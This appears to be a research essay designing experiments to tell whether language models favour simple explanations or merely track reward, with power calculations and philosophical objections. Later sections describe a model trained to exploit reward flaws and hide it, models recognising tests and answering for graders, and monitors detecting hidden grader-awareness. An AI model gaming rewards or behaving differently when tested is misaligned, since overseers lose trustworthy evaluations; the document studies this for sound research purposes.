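*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested whether 26 language models favor simplicity by giving more weight to shorter programs, as Solomonoff's distribution does. The models predicted the next digit in sequences produced by a known set of programs. The study found no evidence that training after pretraining moved the models toward this weighting. But its closest measure of the weighting varied with how much probability a model gave to symbols that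 could not occur, so the result doesn't show that the later training had no effect. The test also measured digit prediction, which is different from choosing an explanation.

### A worked design

Consider a device with two dials, *a* and *b*, and a display that always shows the larger of the two settings. Two rules describe it:

- max(a, b)
- (a + b + |a − b|) / 2

The two rules make the same prediction for every setting, so a verifier that checks predictions must give them equal reward. In a language that has all the operations they use, the simpler rule takes three symbols and the other takes ten. The model sees 20 readings and both rules in random order. It is told in the prompt that either rule will earn one point, and it chooses one to submit.

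To control for answer length, the researchers give each operation an invented name in the prompt. If "larger of" has a long name and the other operations have short ones, both rules take the same number of tokens. In other tasks, the researchers make the name for "larger of" so long that the simpler rule takes more tokens, so a habit of giving short answers would favour the more complicated rule.

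Invented names also reduce the effect of familiarity, since the model has never seen either rule written this way. To control for any remaining effect, the researchers measure the probability the base model gives each rule and keep only pairs with nearly equal probabilities.

The model must also be able to tell which rule is simpler. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. The researchers therefore ask the model, in separate conversations, which rule has fewer symbols.

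A model with no leaning would choose the simpler rule 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, the researchers need

n = [ (1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1 ]² ≈ 194

independent choices. The result is significant if the model chooses the simpler rule about 111 times or more. Asking about the same device 194 times would not do, because the answers would be closely related. If the tasks come in groups of ten similar devices, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 369. Detecting a difference between a trained model at 60% and a base model at 50% takes about 388 independent choices from each. To attribute the difference to the reward, the researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since chance affects each run.

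If the model clearly favored the simpler rule, that would rule out indifference but none of the other possibilities. The researchers would then repeat the tasks with smaller rewards for the simpler rule, from 0.99 points down to 0.5. A model that only tracks reward should switch to the more complicated rule at the smallest difference, while one with a rigid habit should keep choosing the simpler rule even at the largest. A model with an explanatory preference should give up some reward for the simpler rule, and perhaps more when the other rule is much more complicated. Additional tasks would offer three-symbol rules that get some of the readings wrong. A model that habitually chooses the rule with the fewest symbols would pick those too.

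The test should also be able to detect reward-tracking in a model known to do it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and to hide that it does so. If this model appeared to prefer simple explanations even when others earned more reward, the test would be unreliable.

### Can behaviour show what a system prefers?

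There is a more basic objection to all these tests. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot establish an agent's preferences, even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents its preferences, and a planner *p*, which turns those preferences into a policy π:

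p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that policy from that reward function. Consider a system that always gives the best explanation. It could have the goal of explaining well and be good at reaching its goals. It could have the goal of explaining badly and always choose the action that serves that goal worst. Or it could have no goal and a planner that produces these explanations regardless. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every test.

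Mindermann and Armstrong argue that Occam's razor can't exclude the last two descriptions, even though they look contrived. Adding a few instructions to any program for the policy produces a pair with an empty goal and a planner that simply carries out the policy, so this pair is nearly as short as the shortest description of the policy. Putting a minus sign before both the planner and the reward function turns skilled pursuit of good explanations into perfectly inept pursuit of bad ones, and adds only a few bits to the description. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that observation can't supply, for example about how rational the agent is.

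One reply is that the same argument would rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. A physicist could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that happens. This description would also be nearly as short as the shortest one, but few people conclude that simplicity doesn't help. A description that is nearly the shortest is also still not the shortest, so the sensible pair of goal and planner may be the most compact way to generate the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong's case against this is less formal than the rest of their argument.

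The reply works less well against the minus signs, which make the description only slightly longer. Kelly's point about the choice of language also applies, because the ordinary description would be the longer one in a language where the inept planner is basic.

The tests can be useful without identifying a unique set of preferences. They compare three dispositions that predict different behaviour when the reward changes, and any of these predictions can fail. If one disposition's predictions hold, calling it a preference requires assuming that the system is reasonably competent at getting what it aims for. People make the same assumption about each other, and the check that the model can recognise the simpler rule gives the assumption some support.

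### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Højmark and colleagues found that some models identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. One explained that graders would reward this choice. It was tracking reward, but a researcher who looked only at its answer would have concluded that it wasn't. A model could similarly infer that researchers hoped to find a preference for simplicity, and give the simpler rule even when the prompt offered more reward for the more complex one.

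*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* suggests making the test explicit. In its minimal tasks, researchers can vary whether they tell the model that it is taking a test of reward hacking, that hacking would be wrong, and that they don't want the model to hack. Comparing these versions shows how much the model's behaviour depends on how it interprets the test.

Some motives are hard to distinguish from reward-tracking even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes hypothetical systems that care about the reward for a single action but typically behave like systems that care about the reward for the whole task. It also warns that training away obvious reward-seekers could leave systems that seek influence, which are harder to detect.

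### Looking inside the model

Measuring a model's internal activity could help where its behaviour is ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite two results from the AI company Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

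Schulz and Scheuber give an example from animal research of how such an intervention can settle a dispute. After animals receive shocks they can't escape, they fail to escape later shocks that they could. For decades, one explanation was that they had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Another was that passivity is the natural response to long shocks, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both explanations fitted the behavioural experiments. Amat and colleagues then switched off a region at the front of the brain in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. If passivity has to be learned, these rats should not have become passive, because they had control. But the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supports the view that passivity is the natural response.

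A comparable experiment on a language model would suppress its representation of the grader and leave the prompt unchanged. If the model chose general rules because it expected them to bring more reward, it should then choose them less often. If it continued to choose them, researchers could suppress whatever internal signal distinguishes the simpler rule from the more complicated one. If this second change altered the model's choice and the first did not, they would have much better evidence of a preference for explanation than the model's answers alone.
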